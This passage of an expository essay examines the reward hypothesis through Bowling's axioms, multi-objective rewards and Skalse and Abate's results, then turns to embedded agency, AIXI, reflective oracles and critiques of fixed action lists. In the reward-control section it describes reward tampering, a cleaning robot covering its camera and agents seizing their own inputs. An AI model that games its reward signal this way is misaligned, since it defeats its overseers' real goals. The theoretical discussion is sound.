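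Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method that takes a task and a small environment and either produces a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. They tested it on random sets of acceptable policies, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike.

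The example is a weaker objection to the framework as Legg and Hutter define it, because their environments can base the reward on the entire history. Such an environment could give the robot a reward of 1 whenever it plays something different from what it played last. Both acceptable policies would then receive 1 at every step after the first, and the unacceptable ones would receive nothing. Abel and colleagues had set history-based rewards aside, partly because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes such rewards hard to learn. The robot in this example only has to remember one tune. Even where the difficulty gives engineers a good reason to avoid history-based rewards, it doesn't count against the coverage claim.

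### Five axioms

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a goal has to be like for a reward to capture it. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where a lottery assigns probabilities to possible histories. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s when an expected value can represent someone's preferences between gambles:

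- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

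Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the event. The event can therefore make the choice between the two futures matter less, or not at all, but it can't reverse which is better.

Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward captures it. This means that each event can be assigned a reward, and a discount that may vary from event to event, so that the expected discounted total ranks every lottery as the goal does. A goal that breaks even one axiom has no such reward. The proof has a computer-checked version in Lean.

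The preferences of the robot's owner violate the timing axiom. The owner prefers folk to jazz in the hall after hearing jazz in the kitchen, but prefers jazz to folk in the hall after hearing folk in the kitchen.

A goal that satisfies only the first four axioms still has a reward, but one that may depend on the whole history. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives every history $h$ a worth $u(h)$. The reward for an event $t$ is then however much it adds to that worth:

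$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by $t$. These rewards add up to the worth of the final history minus that of the empty one, because all the other terms cancel. Suppose someone values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Winning four dollars earns a reward of 2, and winning five more earns only $\sqrt{9} - \sqrt{4} = 1$. Calculating the second reward requires knowing about the first win.

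### Goals that memory cannot rescue

Some goals break one of the first four axioms, and for these a longer memory is no help. Take an agent that dislikes risk and scores each lottery by its mean minus 0.3 times its variance:

| Lottery | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Half a sure 1, half a sure 4 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.825 |
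| Half the even chance of 0 or 4, half a sure 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |

The agent prefers a sure 1 to the gamble. When each is mixed half and half with a sure 4, it prefers the mixture that contains the gamble, which violates independence. No assignment of worth to the three prizes can produce both preferences, because the first requires $u(1)$ to be more than the average of $u(0)$ and $u(4)$, and the second requires it to be less.

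A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that such an agent is confused about what it wants. Suppose a coin pays 4 on heads, and on tails the agent chooses between a sure 1 and the gamble. Before the toss, planning to gamble if it lands tails scores 2.1, and planning to take the sure 1 scores 1.825. But if the coin lands tails and the agent scores its remaining options afresh, it will abandon its plan and take the sure 1, although nothing unexpected has happened. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) excludes this behaviour with an axiom called dynamic consistency. The agent can keep to its plan and still violate independence, though, if it continues to score the whole lottery, including the 4 it might have won.

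Bowling and colleagues discuss a milder case. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it will add 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. This policy requires remembering the first draw, and they point out that adding that memory to the state fixes the problem. The fix makes the right policy optimal in this game, but it doesn't give a reward that ranks lotteries in general by mean and variance.

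Limits on averages cause the same trouble. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, described problems in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping others within bounds, and suggested that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with several objectives. Suppose a delivery robot should earn as much as possible while using at most 1 unit of energy on average. Job A earns 5 and uses 1 unit. Job B earns 9 but uses 2, so it exceeds the limit and A is better. If a coin flip decides whether the robot does the job or stays at home, both plans are within the limit, and B is better because it earns 4.5 on average against 2.5. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that constrained goals can break independence, and give another example that breaks continuity.

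A more familiar way to break continuity is to treat some outcome as infinitely bad. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an agent for which any chance of a particular disaster is worse than any lottery without it. No finite penalty has this effect. With a penalty of a million, the agent would accept a one-in-two-million chance of disaster for one extra unit of reward, because the expected penalty is half a unit. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough to represent the agent's goal, provided its preferences among safe lotteries satisfy all the usual axioms. The agent compares its options on safety first and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. In one example, an agent gives up a high reward to follow a safer path. From another starting point, both paths are equally risky, so it goes for the reward.

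Few people have such a goal, since anyone who drives to the shops to buy milk accepts a small risk of a fatal accident. An agent that put safety strictly first would also rarely use its second number, because two real options are almost never exactly equally safe. In a known environment with finitely many deterministic policies to choose from, a large enough finite penalty would lead to the same policy as putting safety strictly first. But the size needed depends on the environment, so a designer who doesn't know the environment can't set the penalty in advance.

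Completeness fails when two goods are incomparable. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana from having no preference at all, and refer to the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy. Slightly improving one option tests for the difference. Someone who finds the two fruits equally good will take the apple if it comes with a penny. A judge who is torn between a just sentence and a merciful one will probably still be torn if the just one saves the court a penny. Reward numbers can't represent the judge's position, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

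### Several rewards at once

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a response to the "Reward is enough" paper, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued for using several reward numbers instead of one. Their agent receives a list of rewards at each step, one for each objective. A self-driving car, for example, would have separate rewards for travel time, energy use and harm to people, animals and property.

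Vamplew and colleagues accept that a weighted sum can combine such a list into one number, but point out that some reasonable compromises are not optimal under any weighting. Suppose a mobile clinic can spend ten hours in a northern village, ten hours in a southern one, or four hours in each, because it loses two hours on the road. If the north gets weight $w$ and the south $1 - w$, the three options score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weighting favors visiting both villages, even though a council that judges each day by the worse-served village would prefer it.

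Skalse and Abate (2024) proved more generally, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, that if someone ranks policies by their expected totals on several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if it orders them by a weighted sum of those totals. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goals of putting one objective strictly first, maximising the lowest total, meeting as many targets as possible, or maximising one total while keeping another at or above a minimum.

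These failures don't all have the same remedy. The council that judges each day separately satisfies the first four axioms, and a reward with memory can give it, at the end of the day, the smaller of the two villages' hours. Skalse and Abate's maximin rule applies instead to expected totals. By that rule, the best option is to toss a coin to decide which village gets the clinic, since each village's expected total is then 5 hours. Sending the clinic to either village without a toss scores 0. A coin toss between two equally good options is therefore better than either, which breaks independence. Many people think a fair draw is better than favouritism, so this is more than a mathematical curiosity.

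Skalse and Abate's theorem about risk applies when the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the reward has to work for every possible trajectory. Under these conditions, no Markov reward can turn an agent that maximises total winnings into one that maximises the square root of its winnings, or any other curved function of them. A reward with memory can do so, as the square-root calculation shows.

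All of these results depend on what it means to express a goal. Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank every policy correctly. They admit that the question becomes "rather trivial" if the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a Markov reward can do this by giving 1 for each action that agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test because agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. The easier test also requires the designer to work out the right policy in advance, which leaves the agent with little to do.

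Extra rewards add expressive power. Miura proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of deterministic policies, some list of Markov rewards can pick out that set. The music robot, for example, might get one reward for jazz and another for folk, with a policy counting as acceptable only if its total on each reaches a threshold. A policy that plays only one of the two genres would then fail on the other.

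Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and although parts of the brain may convert these to something like a common scale, the conversion changes with circumstances. This is weak evidence against a single reward, because a single reward can also depend on circumstances, for example by being higher for food when the animal is hungry.

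Vamplew and colleagues' engineering arguments are better. An agent that tracks its objectives separately can adapt quickly if its owners change their priorities, and can explain which objective it sacrificed for another. It can also notice when a trade-off is unlike any it has met. They imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. A system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production could recognise this and ask a human or shut down, whereas an agent with only a single total would have less information to help it do so. These are reasons to build agents with several rewards even if one number could, in principle, represent every goal.

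### Being able to go back

The last kind of goal in Skalse and Abate's paper is about what could happen rather than what does. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it does.

Suppose two robots have this instruction, one in a house where the cellar door locks behind whoever enters and the other in a house where the door opens from both sides. Entering the cellar deserves a penalty only in the first house. But the two robots may have identical histories up to and including the moment they enter, so no single rule that assigns rewards to histories can be right for both. The goal falls outside the five axioms, rather than breaking one of them, because it isn't a preference between histories.

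Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary reward can express any such goal in one known environment, but that if the goal really depends on what is possible, no single ordinary reward can express it in every environment. Abel and colleagues had already found a task that has a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, rewards come from the environment, so each house can have its own. The coverage claim then holds for each house separately, but someone has to find out which doors lock before writing the rewards, and finding that out is part of what we would want an intelligent robot to do.

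### What the replies repair

Defenders of the hypothesis mainly reply that rewards may depend on the whole history, and that an agent with several goals must somehow trade them off in order to act. The critics concede much of this. Vamplew and colleagues agree that an agent with a list of rewards still needs a way to decide, and Skalse and Abate agree that it needs a rule for combining the rewards.

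| Goal | What it breaks | Does a reward with memory repair it? | Does the need to choose repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different music in each room | Timing | Yes | No, since the choice isn't the difficulty |
| Low variance, limits on averages, a fair draw | Independence | No | No, since the agent already has a rule for choosing |
| No chance of disaster | Continuity | No | No, since the agent can rank its options without an exchange rate |
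| Justice and mercy | Completeness | No | In part: it forces a decision but not a comparison |
| Always being able to return | Falls outside the axioms | No | No, since each environment needs its own reward |

The need to choose gives only limited support to the idea that one reward number can stand for every goal. The agent that dislikes variance already reduces everything to a single score, but that score isn't an expected total of rewards. Having to act may push an agent towards completeness, since it must do something when justice and mercy conflict, but it could toss a coin without regarding the two as equal.

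In practice, designers usually define the reward as a weighted sum of terms. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) narrows down the weights by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer. Any nonlinearity has to be within the individual terms, so one term could be the smaller of two villages' hours. This method works for people whose preferences satisfy the axioms. For anyone else, the fitted reward will be an approximation, and Skalse and Abate leave open the question of how much an agent could lose by following such an approximation.

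A third reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. A doctor may think it worse to lose a patient who would have lived without treatment than one who would have died anyway. Critics object that such preferences break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and expose people to money pumps, which are series of trades that look attractive one at a time but together leave the trader poorer. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the preferences can satisfy all four axioms if an outcome includes both what happened and what would have happened under the other treatments. The same approach would help with the clinic, if "the north got the clinic after a fair draw" counts as a different outcome from "the north got the clinic".

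If we redescribe outcomes in enough detail, however, the axioms can't fail. If "4 after risking nothing" and "4 after risking everything" are different prizes, the variance-averse agent's mixtures no longer have a prize in common, and independence never applies to them. The reward hypothesis would then rule out no pattern of choices. The treatment of counterfactual outcomes is more constrained because it adds only facts about what each available option would have led to. A doctor's preferences over these fuller outcomes could still violate independence, so it remains open whether a reward can represent them.

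## What if the agent is part of the world it acts on?

The agent-environment framework treats the agent (with policy $\pi$) and the environment ($\mu$) as separate systems that interact only by exchanging signals. In the Two Coins Game, the player can guess wrong but can't grab the coins or be hit by them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is running the player's mind.

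Real agents are physical objects, and treating them as separate from their environment leaves out three facts about them. The world can damage or change an agent, as when a cleaning robot drives into a flooded cellar and shorts its circuits. An agent can change itself, for example by deleting some of its memory or installing a new program. Other agents can also reason about it, as when a burglar works out when the robot recharges.

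A determined designer can still fit the flooded robot into the framework. If the water destroys the robot, the environment can ignore every later action and give zero reward. If the water only makes the robot turn left when it would have turned right, the environment can swap the two commands. But $\pi$ then describes the commands that an undamaged robot would have sent, rather than those of the actual robot. An agent that plans this way can foresee that its actions will stop working, but not that it will start to choose differently. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that AIXI cannot, even in principle, predict that people will update its source code. They add that an agent that doesn't recognise that something could alter its memory may take large risks.

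### Why AIXI is missing from its own list

AIXI also has trouble with other agents that are as powerful as it is. It considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains a second AIXI is uncomputable, so the universal prior gives it no weight. For the same reason, no environment that AIXI considers contains AIXI itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the worlds it considers.

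Adding AIXI to the list doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that plans over the longer list is a new agent, which that list may not include. In game theory, the grain-of-truth problem is to find a large list that includes the agents that plan best over it.

Some short lists have this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best reply is to cooperate until the other player seems about to defect, and then defect. This is a strategy of the same kind. If the list also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer on the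 list.

AIXI might still play well against another AIXI. Solomonoff's theorem that prediction errors shrink to zero no longer applies, because it requires a computable source. But Demski and Garrabrant note a weaker guarantee that still holds. AIXI's total predictive loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount, so it would forecast its rival about as well as any program could. The existing guarantees about its actions, however, assume that the true environment is on its list.

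### An agent that holds its own reward

In the formal definition, reward comes from the environment. But a physical world contains only events, which someone or something must judge good or bad, and Legg and Hutter concede that reward is an interpretation of the world's state. Their example of pain suggests that reward belongs inside the agent. But if the agent also controlled its reward, the best policy in every environment would be to give itself the maximum reward and do nothing else, so value would no longer measure anything.

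Legg and Hutter's remedy is the separate goal system mentioned earlier, a third component that examines the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. Their formal definition places this component in the environment, outside the agent's control, but a real goal system is an object that an agent can tamper with. Suppose a camera checks the floor and a robot earns a reward whenever the picture shows no dirt. The robot can earn the reward more quickly by covering the lens than by cleaning the floor.

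Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that some kinds of advanced agent would maximise reward by taking direct control of their inputs. The interviewer in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) compares such agents to rats that can stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains.

The framework can describe the robot that covers its camera. Covering the lens is an action, a dark picture is an observation, and the reward is 1. But the framework can't count this behaviour as a failure, because a policy's value depends only on the rewards the agent receives. Calling it a failure requires a goal that refers to the floor rather than to the reward signal.

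### Alexei and Emmy

Genewein and colleagues call universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, "theoretically well understood". Demski and Garrabrant largely agree, but they think the theory covers the wrong kind of agent. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. AIXI is a good model of Alexei, but Emmy is an embedded agent. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting problems into four overlapping areas: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

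In decision theory, it is hard to say what would happen if an agent did something that it can prove it won't do. Suppose a robot can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof that taking the five leads to more money. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One sentence that would give it such a proof is "If I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0." If the robot found a proof of this sentence, it would take the five. The sentence would then be true, because the robot did not take the ten and logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The formal system the robot uses can prove that a proof of the sentence would make it true, and by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove the sentence itself. A robot that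 searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the five.

An agent that uses probabilities also has a problem if it is certain that it won't take the ten, because calculating its expected reward given that it does requires dividing zero by zero. Alexei avoids both problems because his choice isn't a fact about the game.

An agent that is part of the world has to fit its model of the world inside its own head, which is only one part of that world, so it can't model everything in full detail. The model may also affect what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build whatever proves it wrong.

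Robust delegation concerns agents that improve themselves or build successors. Such an agent has to trust something smarter than itself without knowing exactly what its successor will do. People do this on a small scale when they plan a route through a new city but not every step, but it is harder for formal agents. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In their model, naive reasoning lets the agent put off an important task forever, since it can always leave the task to a later version.

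Subsystem alignment is about agents whose parts work against them. An agent that wants to save the world might create a process to raise money, and that process might propose plans that make money but destroy the world.

*Embedded Agency* surveys open problems but doesn't prove that they can't be solved. A defender of AIXI could say that every idealisation leaves something out, and that people have no trouble choosing the ten dollars. Demski and Garrabrant agree that people choose correctly, but say that nobody has a formal account of how. They also accept that a useful theory may describe a machine that nobody could run. They object that AIXI succeeds by being much bigger than its world, so an embedded agent that approximated AIXI would still have several different problems to solve.

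### An agent that the world computes

Orseau and Ring had already proposed a definition of intelligence for embedded agents, which they built in stages. They begin with an agent that has limited time and memory at each step and can rewrite its own program. Next they let the environment alter that program, so that the agent only proposes its next version and the environment determines what it will actually be. Finally, they let the environment run the program as well. The agent is now a region of the world's memory. If $\pi_t$ stands for everything in that region at step $t$, program and data together, the value of a history is

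$$V(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_{t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_1 \ldots \pi_{t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_t) + V(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_t)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next content, $u$ scores the history, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much step $t$ counts. The formula has no actions or observations. The best agent is the highest-value starting program up to a chosen length. The only maximization is in this initial choice, which someone makes before the world starts running.

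One example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and it scores 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside the square can destroy the heart, so the best starting square may have to learn to avoid them. As soon as the grid starts to change, the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur or disappear.

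The paper mainly offers a definition, but it includes one negative result. If the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent matches every other agent's long-run performance in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives all other agents a reward of 1. In the ordinary framework, an environment can't treat two agents that act alike differently in this way, because it receives only their actions.

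The definition assumes that $\rho$ is given, although Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight into" it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the framework elegant but notes that it provides no formula for computing $\rho$, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Orseau and Ring also bypass the problem of self-reference by calculating the value of every candidate program and choosing the best, whether or not it can reason about itself.

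Demski and Garrabrant object that this definition requires a superintelligent designer who stands outside reality, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Both criticisms seem fair. The definition removes the separation between agent and environment, but introduces a new one between designer and world.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Another repair keeps actions and observations but enlarges the list of environments. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with the game of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs and each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

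In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer. A reflective oracle takes a program and a number $p$, and determines whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

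The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

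Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle meets these conditions for every such question. Agents that consult it can treat one another as ordinary parts of the world. When they play a game, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes that each agent has a model of what its possible actions would cause.

Leike and colleagues used the oracle to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their list contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute, and they proved that the best policy for an agent with this list is computable with the same oracle. Reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI built this way, can therefore consider worlds that contain agents like itself. They also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means an ordinary program can get as close as one likes to the oracle's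 answers by repeatedly revising its own, although nobody can tell when they are close enough.

An agent can play badly even if the opponents it can consider include the one it faces. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies without knowing the rules. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing its strategy. But if each starts out nearly certain that any change will bring zero reward forever, they never try one and never find out that this is false.

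Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this trap. Such an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this in any computable environment, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each is playing within that margin of its best reply approaches 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* later used reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. Catt and colleagues had left this as an open problem for Self-AIXI.

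These results assume that computing power is unlimited and that nothing in the environment can overwrite an agent's policy. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but say it is unclear how it would handle repeated self-improvement.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter studied what they call the most direct way to embed AIXI. Their agent, joint AIXI, uses the universal prior to predict the whole sequence of actions and perceptions, as if a single program had produced both. It then plans as AIXI does.

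Wyeth and Hutter tested the idea on an almost trivial environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident that the reward will equal the action. AIXI's predictor doesn't have this problem. Joint AIXI does because it treats its actions as evidence about which program is running the world, so a program can gain weight by predicting the actions well even if it is wrong about the rewards.

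This is a worst-case result. No program could generate the troublesome sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. They also found a partial remedy. The universal prior normally reserves some probability for the sequence ending, because a program may stop producing output. If the probabilities of the possible next symbols are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, provided the interaction never ends. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

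*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues, also has agents predict their own actions. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that describes an agent and its surroundings together. An agent's choice can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do. Similar agents are common, for example AI systems built from the same base model or animals that share genes.

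Suppose two such systems play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Under evidential decision theory, an agent that is 90 per cent sure the other will make the same choice expects $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ from cooperating and $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$ from defecting, so it cooperates. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice has no effect on the other's. If the other cooperates with a fixed probability $q$, cooperating earns $3q$ on average and defecting earns $1 + 4q$, which is always more. Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential decision theory, partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate what is likely given an action rather than what the action causes. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

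Meulemans and colleagues' main theorem assumes that each agent gives some weight to the universe it is actually in. The agents' predictions then become accurate, and their behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each policy is nearly the best one given the agent's own beliefs about the world and about how closely others resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues showed that universal agents can meet this assumption by proving that there is a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They also proved that, under a universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, because a universe of similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than a universe of dissimilar ones.

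The agents must also give every possible history a probability above zero, including histories in which they do things they almost certainly won't do. This prevents the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that it doesn't make an agent's expectations sensible. An agent that always turns left may think that only a cosmic ray striking its circuits could make it turn right. It would then keep turning left because it would expect a disaster if it were damaged enough to turn right.

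### Extension or replacement?

| Proposal | Can the agent consider others like itself? | Can the world rewrite the agent? | Are there still actions and observations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No | Yes |
| Orseau and Ring's definition | Yes, if $\rho$ allows it | Yes | No |
| Reflective AIXI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joint AIXI | No | Only in its predictions | Yes |
| Meulemans and colleagues' agents | Yes | Only in their predictions | Yes |

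"Only in its predictions" means that the agent can consider a hypothesis in which a blow to the head changes its behaviour, but when it looks for the best plan, it assumes it will carry the plan out.

Only Orseau and Ring's definition replaces the framework, and it has the fewest theorems. The other three repairs keep the exchange of signals and extend the framework by changing which environments the agent considers, or whether it treats its own actions as evidence about them.

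*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) suggests how the two approaches might fit together. It starts with a single world that can simulate any algorithm and treats part of it as an automaton with input, output and internal states. The exchange between agent and environment then becomes a way to describe what crosses the automaton's boundary, wherever one draws it. The size of the automaton's internal state space limits what it can remember and compute.

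If this is right, the framework is an approximation that works as long as the boundary between agent and environment holds. It works very well for a program that proves theorems in Lean, and badly for a robot in a flooded cellar, where water can damage the robot itself. The coverage claim still holds, because a designer can always encode the damage as a change in the environment. The claim that AIXI is the upper limit on intelligence is harder to defend, because an embedded agent has to do things that AIXI never does, such as protect its memory, decide whether to trust an upgrade and stop its parts from working against it.

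## Do living things fit a fixed list of actions, observations and goals?

In the agent-environment framework, someone must list the possible actions and perceptions and choose a rule for rewards before the agent and environment can exchange signals. The Two Coins Game, for example, has three possible guesses, three possible results and a reward of a dollar for being right. A newborn baby isn't given such lists and has to work out which sounds are words, what its hands can do and, eventually, what it wants from life. Some critics think that much of intelligence lies in working these things out, and that a theory that starts with the lists already made therefore leaves it out.

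### Before there is a problem to solve

*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) identifies four assumptions in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The first is that the agent has a clear boundary, which also determines what kinds of signal can cross it. The second is that the environment already exists, and that the agent can discover how it behaves but can't change its rules. The third is that the agent has a well-defined goal. The fourth is that the agent starts with a general ability to learn and calculate, although in real agents this ability evolved.

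Weinbaum and Veitas accept that all this is common sense, but they object that whoever sets a goal has already set a problem, and that finding or forming a problem takes intelligence too. A universal goal that included every other goal wouldn't help, because whatever served some of those goals would hinder their opposites.

Weinbaum and Veitas's alternative, open-ended intelligence, is the process by which agents and their surroundings take shape together. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who called the process individuation. Suppose two people who share no language have to cooperate, and one hugs the other hard. The hug could be friendly or a veiled threat. They settle what counts as a signal, and what each wants from the other, only by interacting. Weinbaum and Veitas's main example is evolution, since every organism solves problems that nobody had formulated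 before it existed.

Legg and Hutter's framework assumes less about the environment than Weinbaum and Veitas suggest. The environment's response may depend on the whole history, so one stranger can permanently change how the other behaves, for instance by teaching them a word. The framework fixes only how the other person would respond to every possible history, and neither of them needs to know that. An observer could therefore write down the encounter as an exchange of sounds and movements, but this wouldn't explain how the hug came to mean friendship. Weinbaum and Veitas's concept of open-ended intelligence doesn't explain it in much detail either. They say the concept "can never be spoken of clearly", and they attribute a limited intelligence even to rivers and galaxies, so it excludes as little as the framework does.

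### The uses of a screwdriver

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that nobody could list all the uses of an object in advance, because those uses depend on what the user wants and what else is available, and both keep changing. A screwdriver is for driving screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. These uses are examples of affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals.

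They also say that one use of an object can't be deduced from another. For example, an engine block can serve as a paperweight because it is heavy, as a wine rack because its cylinders are the right width for bottles, and as a coconut cracker because it has hard corners.

Their argument has four premises:

- General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
- Nobody can list the uses of an object in advance or deduce one use from another.
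- An algorithm can't go beyond the objects, properties and rules it starts with, except by combining them.
- Only organisms, which keep themselves alive by continually rebuilding their own parts, have goals, and nothing is useful to something without goals.

"How Organisms Come to Know the World" concludes that no algorithm can be generally intelligent, even if it controls a robot. Its example is a robot that has to open coconuts using only an engine block. By moving at random, the robot might learn that the block is hard and sharp, and also that it slides to the left when pushed, but it has no way to tell which of these discoveries is progress. If the solution takes several steps and only the last brings visible improvement, the robot can find it only by luck.

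This is an argument against algorithms, not directly against the framework. Roli and colleagues themselves note that Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent is broad enough to include organisms, and a policy in Legg and Hutter's sense doesn't have to be computable. But their conclusion that some behaviour of organisms is beyond any computer requires that no fixed list of signals can capture what an organism does. If an organism had a finite list of possible signals and a finite life, a large enough table could store its response to every possible history, and a computer could look up each response.

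### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a robot called R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still adding to the list of things to ignore when its bomb goes off.

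All three robots suffer from the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term for a narrow problem in logic-based AI, that of representing what changes and what stays the same after an action. Dennett uses it for the broader problem of finding the knowledge that matters in time to act on it. People solve this broader problem whenever they make a midnight snack, relying on facts such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives without stopping to check them.

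A designer could easily encode R1's task in the framework, with motor commands as actions, camera images as observations, and a reward of 1 if the battery survives. All three robots would then earn 0. These scores are correct, but they don't distinguish R1, which considered too little, from its successors, which considered too much. The framework doesn't specify which parts of the history the agent should consider, or how it should work out an action from them before the bomb goes off. AIXI avoids this problem only because it has unlimited time to consider everything. The designer has already decided part of what is relevant by giving the robot a camera rather than, say, a thermometer.

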